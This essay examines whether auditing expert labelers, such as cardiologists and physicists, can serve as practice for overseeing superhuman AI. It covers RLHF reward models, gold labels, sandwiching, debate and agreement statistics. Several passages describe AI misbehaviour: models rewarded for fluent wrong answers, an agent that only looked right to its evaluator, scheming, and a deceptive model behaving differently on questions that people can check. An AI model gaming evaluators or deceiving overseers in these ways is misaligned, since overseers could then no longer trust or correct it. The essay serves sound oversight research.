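# Whether auditing human expert labelers is a useful rehearsal for overseeing superhuman AI

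## Expert labelers and the problem of checking people who know more

Expert labelers are specialists, such as doctors, lawyers, bankers and mathematicians, whom AI developers pay to write, rank or grade the material that trains and tests their models. The researchers who commission this work have to audit, or check, it, often knowing far less about the field than the labeler does. Supervising an AI system that knows more than any person is a similar but harder problem, and some people in AI safety think that auditing expert labelers could serve as practice for it.

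Expert labeling is a large business. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Lora Kelley's August 2026 New York Times report, which also ran in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In January, the company said it paid about $2 million a day, at an average of $86 an hour (Fortune, 2026).

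### How human feedback trains a language model

A language model is first trained to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large model that had only this training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name but went on to add text about governors, senators and calendar details. A model with further training answered in two sentences.

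Human feedback supplies part of that further training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired 40 contractors using a screening test that partly measured how well they agreed with the researchers. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeler would prefer. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the first model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. Labelers preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to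 those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The reward model is where a labeler's judgment enters the machinery. In the version that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used to train models to summarize Reddit posts, it gives every answer a score r, and the gap between two scores stands for the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

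P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point above B, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that the labeler prefers A. If A scores two points above B, the chance is 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labelers' actual choices as closely as possible. In the last step, a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point and producing text unlike anything the labelers saw. The formula does not take into account whether A is true. If labelers tend to prefer fluent wrong answers, the reward model will score them highly, and the last step will train the model to produce more of them.

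### Gold labels, and why developers turned to specialists

Developers therefore need a way to tell good labels from bad ones. They usually use gold labels, which are answers that the researcher treats as correct and uses to score other people's labels. In an early case described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the labeling company Scale mixed benchmark items in with the real work and used them to keep a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability. Even so, the researchers and the labelers picked the same summary of a Reddit post only 38 percent of the time.

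Stiennon and colleagues, who took up the same task a year later, reported that the earlier models had ended up writing summaries that the labelers liked and the researchers thought fairly poor. Their remedy was close management. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, sent regular feedback and tracked agreement throughout the project. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. (The 38 and the 77 do not compare directly, since the later labelers chose between only two summaries at a time.)

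Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, and they hired labelers because they could not make tens of thousands of comparisons themselves. Anyone on the team could read a Reddit post and its two-line summary and see whether a label made sense.

That stopped being enough once developers wanted models to do professional work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes the industry's worry that chatbots trained on general ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. Software was an exception, because a computer can run code to test whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down in detail what a good one contains.

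Such a list of criteria is called a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 dialogues for HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots. An automated grader can apply the same criterion repeatedly, so a physician's mistake in writing one may do more damage than a mistake in a single ranking.

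Researchers have also handed off much of the checking. *ProfBench* (2025), a test of professional tasks, relied on 38 people with doctorates, MBAs or equivalent experience. An outside vendor recruited and managed them, and reviewers with experience in each field approved their work at each stage. Of the criteria these specialists wrote, 41.4 percent drew at least one request for improvement. *ProfBench* presents this as a sign of high standards, but it may also mean that many first drafts were poor, and a researcher outside the field would struggle to tell which explanation is right. Credentials offer only limited help. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 machine-learning papers that drew on experts and found that many gave no criteria for who counted as one.

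### A cardiologist's ranking

A medical trial illustrates the difficulty. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) had general cardiologists assess 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked with AMIE, an experimental diagnostic system from Google, and another worked without it. Subspecialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing which was which. They preferred the assisted assessment 46.7 percent of the time and the unassisted one 32.7 percent, and called the rest a tie.

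Suppose a machine-learning researcher with no medical training receives one of those comparisons as training data: two assessments of the same patient and a subspecialist's verdict that the first is better. The researcher can confirm that the form is complete and that the written reasons concern the right patient. A careful reader could also catch some medical errors. In one case, AMIE's output mentioned excess muscular ridges inside the heart's main pumping chamber that were not in the imaging report, and it withdrew the finding when the cardiologist asked about it. Someone with no medical knowledge could in principle have found that error by comparing the two texts.

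There are other errors that a layperson could not catch. AMIE also concluded that two measurements of how much blood a patient's heart pumped out with each beat contradicted each other, so one had to be wrong. Both were right, and the patient had received treatment between the two tests. A cardiologist discovered this by going back to the chart, but a layperson would have mistaken the false alarm for careful reading.

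Even a sincere and competent preference may leave out what the researcher most needs to know. *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with a different design, compared AMIE's own assessments with those of general cardiologists. Subspecialists preferred AMIE's on five of ten points and rated the two equal on the others, but AMIE made clinically significant errors more often. A researcher who saw only the preferences would have trained the model towards the answers with more of those errors.

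The obvious next step is to ask a second cardiologist, who may disagree with the first. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's response met a given criterion, and found that the physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases. Weeding out bad graders would barely have helped, since removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and divided over the borderline ones. A comparison between two competent assessments is likely to depend on similarly borderline points, so the researcher may end up with two verdicts and no way to choose between them. Even if the two cardiologists agree, they may be making the same mistake.

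### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. The term's meaning has shifted in much the same way as the labeler's job. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. In the first, from 2016, the problem is a shortage of time, and the goal is to make good use of limited human oversight. In the second, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), the problem is a shortage of knowledge, because the systems may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers have proposed several methods, but according to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no known documented case of a leading AI developer using one in production.

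Such methods are hard to test, because if nobody can judge the system's work, nobody can tell whether the oversight succeeded. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching, as part of a case for practicing on existing models. The experimenter picks a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists or from anything specialists have written. The specialists score the result only at the end.

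Bowman and colleagues illustrate the idea with medical advice. People with no clinical training try to make a language model give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or medical textbooks. They might ask the same question in many different ways and keep only the answers that stay consistent. Once the non-experts are satisfied, clinicians examine the model's behavior and compare it with that of a model supervised by clinicians. The gap between the two measures how far the non-experts' method fell short. The experimenters then revise the method and start again, aiming to find one that works on the first attempt without the clinicians. The design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who direct a model to build software they could not build themselves. Early results were encouraging but incomplete.

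The clinicians in this example act as the referee, the party who has the right answer and can judge afterwards whether the oversight worked. An answer key can do the same job, and Bowman and colleagues used the keys of existing multiple-choice tests in their first experiment. The referee's role also complicates the comparison with labeler audits.

| Arrangement | Who oversees | Who does the work | Who can referee |
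|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Non-experts | A model that knows more than they do | Experts who know more than the model, or an answer key |
| Labeler audit | A researcher | An expert labeler | Often nobody |
| Superhuman model | All humans | The model | No human |

Bowman and colleagues see the non-experts' position as analogous to the position everyone will be in with more capable models. The labeler audit is closer to that future in one respect, because a researcher who doubts a cardiologist's ranking often has no one to settle the matter. This is partly a question of money, since a developer could pay a panel of subspecialists to rule on the hardest cases, at least until the labelers are themselves the leading people in their field. No such panel exists for a superhuman model.

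Even then, people would have some evidence. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks beyond any single expert's competence. Each specialist only rules out a wrong answer, and the paper shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from many such judgments without a full answer key. The method still needs specialists who are right about their own part of the problem.

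In a labeler audit, unlike the other two arrangements, a human does the work under review. People disagree about whether auditing expert labelers teaches anything about overseeing a superhuman model, and the answer depends a good deal on what one wants from the practice.

### Three meanings of "useful"

An audit might give a team skill and tools, such as the instructions, chat room and agreement tracking that Stiennon and colleagues set up. A team that has run such a system once will presumably run the next one better, and it doesn't need a referee to improve in this way. But a team can also become quick and well organized at a procedure that misses most of the errors.

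Evidence about which auditing methods work is harder to get. Suppose the researcher rejects the cardiologist's ranking because the written reasons seem thin. Unless someone later establishes whether the ranking was right, the researcher can't learn from this case whether thin reasons are a good ground for rejection, and more cases like it wouldn't help. An audit can provide this evidence only if the right answer can be established for at least some of the cases, or if the researcher has planted errors in advance and can count how many the audit finds.

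Practice might also give early warning of failures. This is a less demanding use, since one discovered failure can show that a method breaks down, although finding none proves little. In the first Reddit summarization project, for example, the labelers were satisfied and the model had learned what they rewarded, but the summaries were still not what the researchers wanted. The researchers noticed because they could judge the summaries themselves. If the task had been assessing heart patients, the same mismatch could have lasted for the whole project without the researchers noticing.

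## The argument that auditing experts is practice for overseeing AI

The case for treating labeler audits as practice rests on a likeness between two working relationships. It has three steps:

1. A researcher can't directly verify an expert labeler's work, and people won't be able to directly verify a superhuman model's. In both cases, the overseer ends up rewarding work for how good it looks.
2. The failures that follow come from that relationship, whatever kind of mind does the work.
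3. An oversight method that works or fails with human experts is therefore evidence about whether it would work or fail with AI.

### The physicist and the layperson

An early statement of the argument appears in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI, who spent the second half of 2019 looking for ways to get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. They imagine hiring a physicist to answer physics questions and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. Because the layperson can't see most of the work behind a careful answer, a confident guess may earn as much as an answer that took an afternoon to check. This encourages lazy and incorrect answers.

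One of the team's questions shows how easily this could happen. An ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same? The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. But an articulate physicist could give a layperson a plausible reason for either wrong answer.

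Barnes and colleagues expect the same trouble from an AI system that knows more physics than any human, if its reward depends on human evaluations. They conclude that if non-experts can find a way of rewarding experts that reliably produces helpful answers, developers can use a similar method to train AI on tasks that people can't evaluate. They also conclude that training AI systems with superhuman expertise will probably be difficult too if non-experts can't find such a method.

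### Whether the kind of mind matters

A reward for looking good can cause trouble even when nobody is dishonest. Barnes and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI experiment in which an agent in a three-dimensional simulation learned the wrong behavior because it looked right in the two-dimensional video clip shown to the human evaluator. A lazy physicist presumably knows that the answer is lazy, but the agent needn't have known that its behavior was wrong to mislead the evaluator.

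Economists have long studied this relationship as the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who knows more about it and may want something different. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare getting AI to do what people want to writing a contract that can't cover every situation. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have terms for what AI researchers call scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

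The economists' terms are easier to apply to AI than their results. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, searched widely and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The vast majority of the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, and small changes in a model's assumptions can greatly change its conclusions.

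Experiments offer a more direct test. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both sides of a market game that economists had already run with people. Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 points and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes either kind. A customer whose problem is fixed gets 10 points, minus the price. The expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, by selling the expensive one for a small problem, or by giving the cheap one and charging for the expensive one.

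One remedy is to let customers see which treatment they got and pay the price for that one. In theory, this is enough. An expert who charges 3 points for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 point either way, so has no reason to lie, and customers who understand this will choose that expert. Total earnings in a market of four experts and four customers then double, from 12 points to 24. Customers can choose an expert by comparing two profit margins, without diagnosing anything, so this is the kind of mechanism that Barnes and colleagues were looking for.

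When the models played the game over 16 rounds, the remedy did no better than having no rules. The customers looked at how low the prices were and ignored the margins. Letting them recognize experts they had dealt with before had no consistent effect on overall earnings either. Both remedies worked less reliably than they did in data from human players, and often had the opposite effect. Forcing experts to fix the customer's problem did work in single-round games, as it does with people.

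The results are evidence against assuming that a remedy will carry over just because the two situations have the same structure. They don't show that the kind of mind matters, because models played the customers as well as the experts, and some of the difference may come from the customers. Also, no one trained the models on their earnings, which is the step where the damage should occur according to the physicist argument.

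### What a success or a failure would show

The warning is the stronger of Barnes and colleagues' two conclusions if human experts are easier to oversee than AI. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) offers some evidence that they are. In single-round versions of the same game, markets with human experts and human customers generally did better than those with AI experts, because the human experts cared more about their customers and the customers trusted them more. A method that can't get good work out of people who are partly inclined to provide it will probably do no better with a system that may lack that inclination. Success with people is weaker evidence about AI, because it may depend on their goodwill.

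Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all oversight methods work with human experts, and that 40 percent of those also work with AI, compared with 5 percent of the methods that fail with people. An untried method then has a 22.5 percent chance of working with AI (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05). If it succeeds with people, the chance rises to 40 percent, but the method would still probably fail with AI. If it fails with people, the chance drops to 5 percent, which nearly rules it out.

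For someone who expects failure from the start, a success is more informative than a failure. If only one method in ten works with people, and the other numbers stay the same, an untried method has an 8.5 percent chance of working with AI. A failure with people lowers that only slightly, to 5 percent, while a success raises it almost fivefold.

Barnes and colleagues were developing debate, a method in which two knowledgeable parties argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less. They would count a result as positive only if the method held up against the hardest questions and the most devious dishonest arguments the team could come up with. A single question on which a dishonest debater could reliably win was enough for a negative result. Nobody tries that hard to beat an ordinary labeler audit, so a clean record is weaker evidence that the audit works.

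A method's failure with people is also weaker evidence against it when the method needs something that only software can provide. In debates run by Barnes and colleagues, dishonest debaters could avoid being caught by reinterpreting what they had said earlier. The team wanted to question several copies of a debater, each from an earlier point in the debate, without letting the copies confer. Developers can copy a model, but the team could only approximate this with people, for instance by using teams of two.

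Erlei found another possible advantage of software. When human experts could hand their decisions to a language model, and customers could see which goal the expert had given it, the market did better than one made up only of people. A customer can't inspect a human expert's goals in this way. (The instructions a model receives aren't necessarily the goals it has learned in training, so the advantage may be smaller for a system that people don't trust in the first place.)

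### Practice for the overseers

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed that researchers run some of their experiments entirely with people, a few of whom would play the AI. They adapted the idea from research on how people use computers, in which a hidden person sometimes operates a machine that the user thinks is automatic, but in their version everyone would know that a person was playing the AI. AI safety researchers at the time worked mostly with video games, robotics and simple grid worlds. Irving and Askell worried that the human side of oversight might fail only in more realistic settings, such as conversations about questions of value, which AI could not yet handle.

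That reason for using people is much weaker now that a language model can play the expert, as it does in sandwiching. But Irving and Askell also thought debate might amplify judges' strengths and weaknesses, so that strong judges would reach answers they couldn't have reached alone, while biased or weak ones would do worse than before. People will be the judges whether the expert is a physicist or a model. What researchers learn about themselves from auditing labelers, such as how easily a fluent explanation sways them, should therefore carry over to overseeing AI more reliably than what they learn about experts.

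In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) makes a related argument for gaining practical know-how early. The essay is about people supervising language models, but much of the know-how it lists concerns managing people: which judges to select, how to train them and how much practice to give them, how to word questions, and how to combine answers and check their quality. Cotra thinks most of this knowledge would probably have emerged eventually, but that having it sooner could matter a lot if AI advances quickly.

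This is the most secure part of the argument because it doesn't require human experts and AI to fail in the same way. It is less clear whether commercial audits provide the right practice. Unlike the overseers in sandwiching experiments, a company buying medical labels can hire another specialist whenever it doubts the first. It may get better data, but it learns little about how to check labels without specialists.

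### The business owner and the lawyer

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, liked the idea of sandwiching when he commented on Cotra's essay. But he gave 80 percent odds that nobody would find a solution that worked across different fields without major conceptual progress. Cotra answered that few people had tried, so nobody knew whether the problem was fairly easy or very hard. Wentworth replied that there was an enormous amount of evidence, because people had been dealing with very similar problems for centuries.

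Wentworth's main example is a business owner who needs a lawyer to write a contract. The owner has a rough idea of what they want but doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. Solving the sandwiching problem here would mean getting a contract as good as one the owner would write if they were also an expert in contract law, and Wentworth doesn't think anyone has a good way to do that. He says he has seen the same problem with product designers who can't code and with mortgage customers whose salesman means well.

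If Wentworth is right, people have been rehearsing for AI oversight for a very long time, with discouraging results. He treats experience with human experts as evidence about AI. The economist Robin Hanson does the same in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* but reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. Hanson argues that the large literature on how agents fail their principals doesn't fit the fear that AI agents will leave humanity catastrophically worse off.

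Research on childbirth gives some support to both. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi 2016) found that mothers who were physicians were about 10 percent less likely to have a cesarean section than other mothers, and had better health outcomes. Where patients went for care explained only a quarter of the difference. Financial incentives affected how doctors treated the other mothers but had little effect on how they treated fellow physicians. Knowing the field does seem to protect a client, as Wentworth says. But most of the mothers without that knowledge would presumably have received the same treatment if they had had it, so the results fall well short of showing that delegation itself fails.

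The lawyer example also mixes two problems. The physicist gives bad answers because the pay rewards appearances, while the lawyer and the mortgage salesman may be trying their best and fall short because they don't know what the client wants. This second problem is smaller when a researcher asks a cardiologist which of two assessments is more accurate, since the answer doesn't depend on the researcher's tastes. The problem returns when the researcher has to decide what "better" should mean and doesn't know enough medicine to ask.

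In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth argues that ignorant clients don't get better at this with repeated attempts because they often don't realize that an expert has failed them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he applies this to the things in his house. He says that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws because buyers don't notice them.

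One commenter on the later essay had the opposite experience and mostly found that popular products contained clever ideas the commenter had missed. The commenter also pointed out that civilization depends on people relying on work they couldn't have done themselves. A review of the earlier essay makes a similar argument, that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If it weren't, someone who had solved the problem of controlling AI would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong answer.

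How much easier it is to check work than to do it depends on the work. A commenter on Cotra's essay gave the example of designing a room-temperature superconductor. If a design looked good but didn't work, people would probably find out before long. There is no comparable test for a cardiologist's ranking of two competent assessments, which is closer to the cases that worry Wentworth.

Wentworth's explanation also weakens his own evidence. If clients seldom find out whether a contract was done well, then centuries of contracts gave them little practice at overseeing experts. Ordinary business rarely provides someone who can judge the work. Sandwiching experiments do, but few had been run when Cotra wrote, and not many more when a reader reviewed the essay 20 months later, although many people were by then using human feedback to train language models.

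Making experts liable for bad work is one remedy that works well, but it too requires someone who can show that the work was bad. Erlei and Meub note that fraud or negligence by an expert is often impossible to prove.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered Wentworth differently. He suggested that a business owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as an expert. A year of study is impractical for one contract, but AI might make something equivalent feasible. Shah had in mind Christiano's proposal that a person pass parts of a question to simulated copies of themselves, who pass smaller parts to further copies. In principle, 2^100 copies of the business owner could work on the contract together. Another example in the discussion was a person choosing a house, who could send a separate copy to check each feature of each neighborhood.

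This only works if the question breaks into pieces small enough for each copy to handle, and Cotra acknowledges that there is no guarantee of that. Wentworth calls the arrangement an infinite bureaucracy and expects it to repeat the usual problems of delegation at every level.

Shah may be right about AI, but his answer undermines much of the case for practicing on people. If good oversight requires a year of study for every question, or more helpers than there are people, a researcher can't practice it by checking labels. A failed audit would also be little evidence about whether the more intensive method could work. The lawyer example is still good evidence that clients who don't know the field do worse than those who do, and that hiring more lawyers won't make up the difference. It is much weaker evidence about what a client could achieve with a method designed for the purpose and tested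 against known answers.

### Overseers who learn the field

Overseers can also improve by learning the subject. Wentworth recommends this, and expects that a client who knows somewhat more will usually do better than one who knows less, even if neither is an expert. In ordinary organizations, according to the blogger yondonfu's *Supervising unreliable experts*, a supervisor who sits in on a peer review hears what one expert asks another and gradually learns which questions expose a weak assumption. Barnes and colleagues also used such learning when they looked for physics questions that confused intelligent judges but that the experimenters could understand, if necessary by studying the answers first.

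Researchers may learn the subject as they audit, which helps a company that wants better labels but makes it harder to tell what the practice has taught them about oversight. Suppose a researcher catches twice as many bad cardiology rankings in December as in January. The checking procedure may have improved, or the researcher may have learned some cardiology. A better procedure might also help with tax law or organic chemistry, but a year of learning cardiology would not. Cotra wanted sandwiching projects to avoid procedures that depend on the researchers' own understanding of a field in ways that wouldn't transfer to other fields. Barnes and colleagues could separate better procedures from subject knowledge to some extent, because the experimenters studied the physics and the judges did not. In a labeler audit, the same researcher may be both experimenter and judge.

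## How researchers check labels they could not have written

A researcher who doesn't know the field can still check labels indirectly. They can slip in questions with known answers, compare several experts' labels, bring in a more senior expert, ask for written reasons, or tie pay to other experts' verdicts. All these methods assume something about how experts go wrong, and an assumption that is reasonable for cardiologists may not be for a superhuman model.

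### How GPQA's makers checked their questions

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry for testing AI models. One of its makers described the checking process in an NYU post. An expert took about half an hour to write a question. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave comments, the writer revised it once, and a third expert tried it. Three non-experts also tried it. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the whole set cost about $120,000, not counting that maker's salary.

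The experts who checked the questions chose the writer's answer only 65 percent of the time, so up to 35 percent of the questions might have been faulty. But some of the disagreements could have been the checkers' mistakes. The makers read every response and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the checker had acknowledged or described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreements raises the agreement rate to 74 percent.

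The non-experts who attempted GPQA's questions got 34 percent right with unrestricted use of the web, according to labindex, a catalogue of AI tests. Guessing would have got 25 percent. They spent more than 35 minutes on each question on average and could win large bonuses for right answers. A researcher who tried to verify an expert's answers by looking things up would be in much the same position. That researcher would presumably do better with more ordinary labels, because GPQA was designed to have questions that a web search couldn't answer.

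Developers mostly use Diamond, a subset of GPQA with 198 questions that both checkers answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. Meeting this standard doesn't guarantee that a question is sound, since an expert can pick the right option for the wrong reason. The NYU post describes a quantum computing question with muddled wording and a wrong formula. The first checker liked it a lot. The second noticed the wording, but only after the single round of revision was over. A physicist who later contacted the makers could still tell which answer was right.

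A model can presumably learn to do the same, so part of a very high score may come from predicting question writers' mistakes. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the best score by September 2026 was 95.45 percent, or about 189 of 198 questions. labindex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8 percent of the questions, or 16, may be invalid. If so, the top model matched the official answer on at least 7 of those 16, while guessing would match about 4. The difference is too small to prove anything, but one would expect it if models learn some of the writers' mistakes.

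### Hidden questions with known answers

Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, interviewed 12 members of teams building AI to read medical images in four specialties. Only one of the four teams hid gold-labeled images among the rest once large-scale labeling had started. That team caught a labeler who worked much faster than everyone else and marked almost every image as healthy. The labeler's overall accuracy was not dramatically lower than the others', because few of the images showed disease. If 5 percent of images show disease, marking every image healthy is right 95 percent of the time.

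The team found the problem by scoring diseased and healthy images separately, which takes a lot of gold labels. At a disease rate of 5 percent, 100 hidden images would include only about five diseased ones, so a team needs either a much larger set or one with extra diseased cases. The other teams relied on spot checks, mainly because a suitable gold set was too hard or expensive to get. Freeman and colleagues point out that those teams may have had similar labelers without noticing.

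Hidden questions are good at catching inattentive labelers but worse at catching a mistake that most specialists make, because specialists usually write the gold labels too. If a gold label contains the mistake, a labeler who avoids it will lose points. Gold labels from another source, such as a biopsy or a record of what later happened to the patient, avoid this problem.

People can write gold labels for a superhuman model only on questions they can answer, which are the questions where they need the least help. A good score on those is evidence about how the model does on questions they can't answer only if it approaches both kinds in the same way, and a deceptive model might not.

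### Agreement between independent experts

A team without gold labels can ask two or more experts to label the same item separately and count how often they agree. The raw count can mislead in the same way as raw accuracy. Two labelers who each mark a random 5 percent of images as diseased will agree on 90.5 percent of them (0.95² + 0.05²) without having looked at any. Researchers therefore often use a measure called Cohen's kappa, which takes out the agreement one would expect by chance:

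κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two random labelers score 0, and labelers who always agree score 1.

One of the medical-imaging teams tracked a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, on small pilot batches. When the score was too low, the team asked labelers how they had understood the question, rewrote the instructions and tried again. Another team skipped this step and found that half its labelers had read a question one way and half the other, which made at least half the data useless. Low agreement can therefore be a sign of a problem even when nobody knows the right answers, though high agreement is harder to interpret.

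Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on about 75 percent of items (0.85² + 0.15²). The majority answer is right on about 94 percent of items (0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15).

Now suppose all three learned the same mistaken doctrine during their training, and it gives the wrong answer on 10 percent of items. Each expert must then be right on about 94.4 percent of the other items (0.85 / 0.90) to stay at 85 percent accuracy overall. Any two of them always agree on the items the doctrine gets wrong and agree on 89.5 percent of the rest, so overall agreement rises to about 91 percent (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.895). The majority is always wrong on those items and nearly always right on the rest, so its accuracy falls to about 89 percent (0.90 × 0.991).

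| | Independent errors | Shared doctrine | Three identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each labeler is right | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Two labelers agree | 75% | 91% | 100% |
| Kappa, if half the answers are yes | 0.49 | 0.81 | 1 |
| The majority is right | 94% | 89% | 85% |
| A unanimous verdict is right | 99% | 88% | 85% |

Agreement has risen while accuracy has fallen, even after correcting agreement for chance. A researcher who saw only the agreement figures would hire the three less accurate experts.

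If three copies of a model always give the same answer, asking all three is no better than asking one. Developers can make the copies' answers vary by adding some randomness to the model's choice of words. This exposes mistakes that the model makes some of the time, but not those it makes every time.

Guidelines can also lead labelers to make the same error. The medical-imaging teams gave labelers guidelines of up to 87 pages. An ophthalmologist on one team told Freeman and colleagues that the team's best labeler was an optometrist, because glaucoma specialists tended to trust their instincts and disregard the guidelines. Following the guidelines makes labels more consistent, which is useful for training a model. But if the guidelines contain a mistake, everyone who follows them will repeat it, and a specialist who ignores them will look like a poor labeler.

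### Estimating reliability without gold labels

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each labeler's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. The method starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's. It scores the labelers against those answers, gives more weight to those who scored well, works out new answers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The full version estimates each type of mistake separately, so it could also identify a labeler who marks everything as healthy.

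A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose two labelers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, whatever the true answer is, and their errors are independent. The rate at which they agree, a₁₂, then satisfies:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three labelers form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies. A researcher can solve for all three as long as the labelers do better than chance. In the example with independent errors, each pair agrees on 74.5 percent of items. Doubling that rate, as a proportion, and subtracting 1 gives 0.49, which equals (2p − 1)², where p is each expert's accuracy. So 2p − 1 is 0.7, and the method correctly estimates each expert's accuracy at 85 percent.

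For the three experts who share a doctrine, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 95 percent, ten points too high. The result can be worse if one expert rejects the doctrine. If the third expert does so and is right on 94.4 percent of all items, that expert agrees with each of the others only 81 percent of the time. The calculation then gives the dissenter an accuracy of 85 percent and the other two 95 percent, almost exactly the reverse of their true accuracies.

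Experts' errors are rarely fully independent, even without a mistaken doctrine, because people tend to go wrong on the same difficult cases. But cardiologists who trained in different countries or worked with different patients will have some different blind spots. Copies of a single model won't, so they would all appear perfect under this method. Models from different developers might be more useful, although they learn from much of the same text.

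### Adjudication by a more senior expert

Teams often send disputed items to a more senior adjudicator, which works very well if the experts' errors are independent. In the first example, the three experts disagree on 38 percent of items, and an adjudicator who was always right would raise the accuracy of the final labels from 94 to 99.7 percent. With the shared doctrine, the experts disagree on only 14 percent of items, and the same adjudicator would raise accuracy from 89 to 90 percent. The adjudicator would never see the items affected by the doctrine, because nobody disputes them. A team can reduce this problem by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed.

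Auditors can settle disputes over labels by discussion rather than seniority. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models with 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Students from top American universities solved two samples of 200 questions in full. The organizers, the students and the question writers then discussed each suspected error until they reached a consensus. In several cases, a simple vote would have rejected a correct official answer, because only one reviewer knew of the evidence that confirmed it, such as a decades-old paper.

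No human has the greater expertise needed to adjudicate a superhuman model's answers. An even more capable model could adjudicate, but someone would then have to check that model. Discussion looks more promising because it requires only that one party can point to something the others can recognize once they see it.

### Written justifications

Experts can also explain their answers, which gives the researcher a chance to check the substance of a label, but checking takes time. Every question in *Humanity's Last Exam* came with a written solution, but Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) told reviewers they didn't need to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes.

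Many of those solutions were faulty. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba rechecked the exam. Of the mathematics questions that didn't pass the first round of checks, 60 percent had a correct answer but 66 percent had a faulty solution, so at least a quarter had both. A solution could be faulty because it left out a step or used confusing notation. A reader who rejected answers with bad explanations would have thrown out many correct ones.

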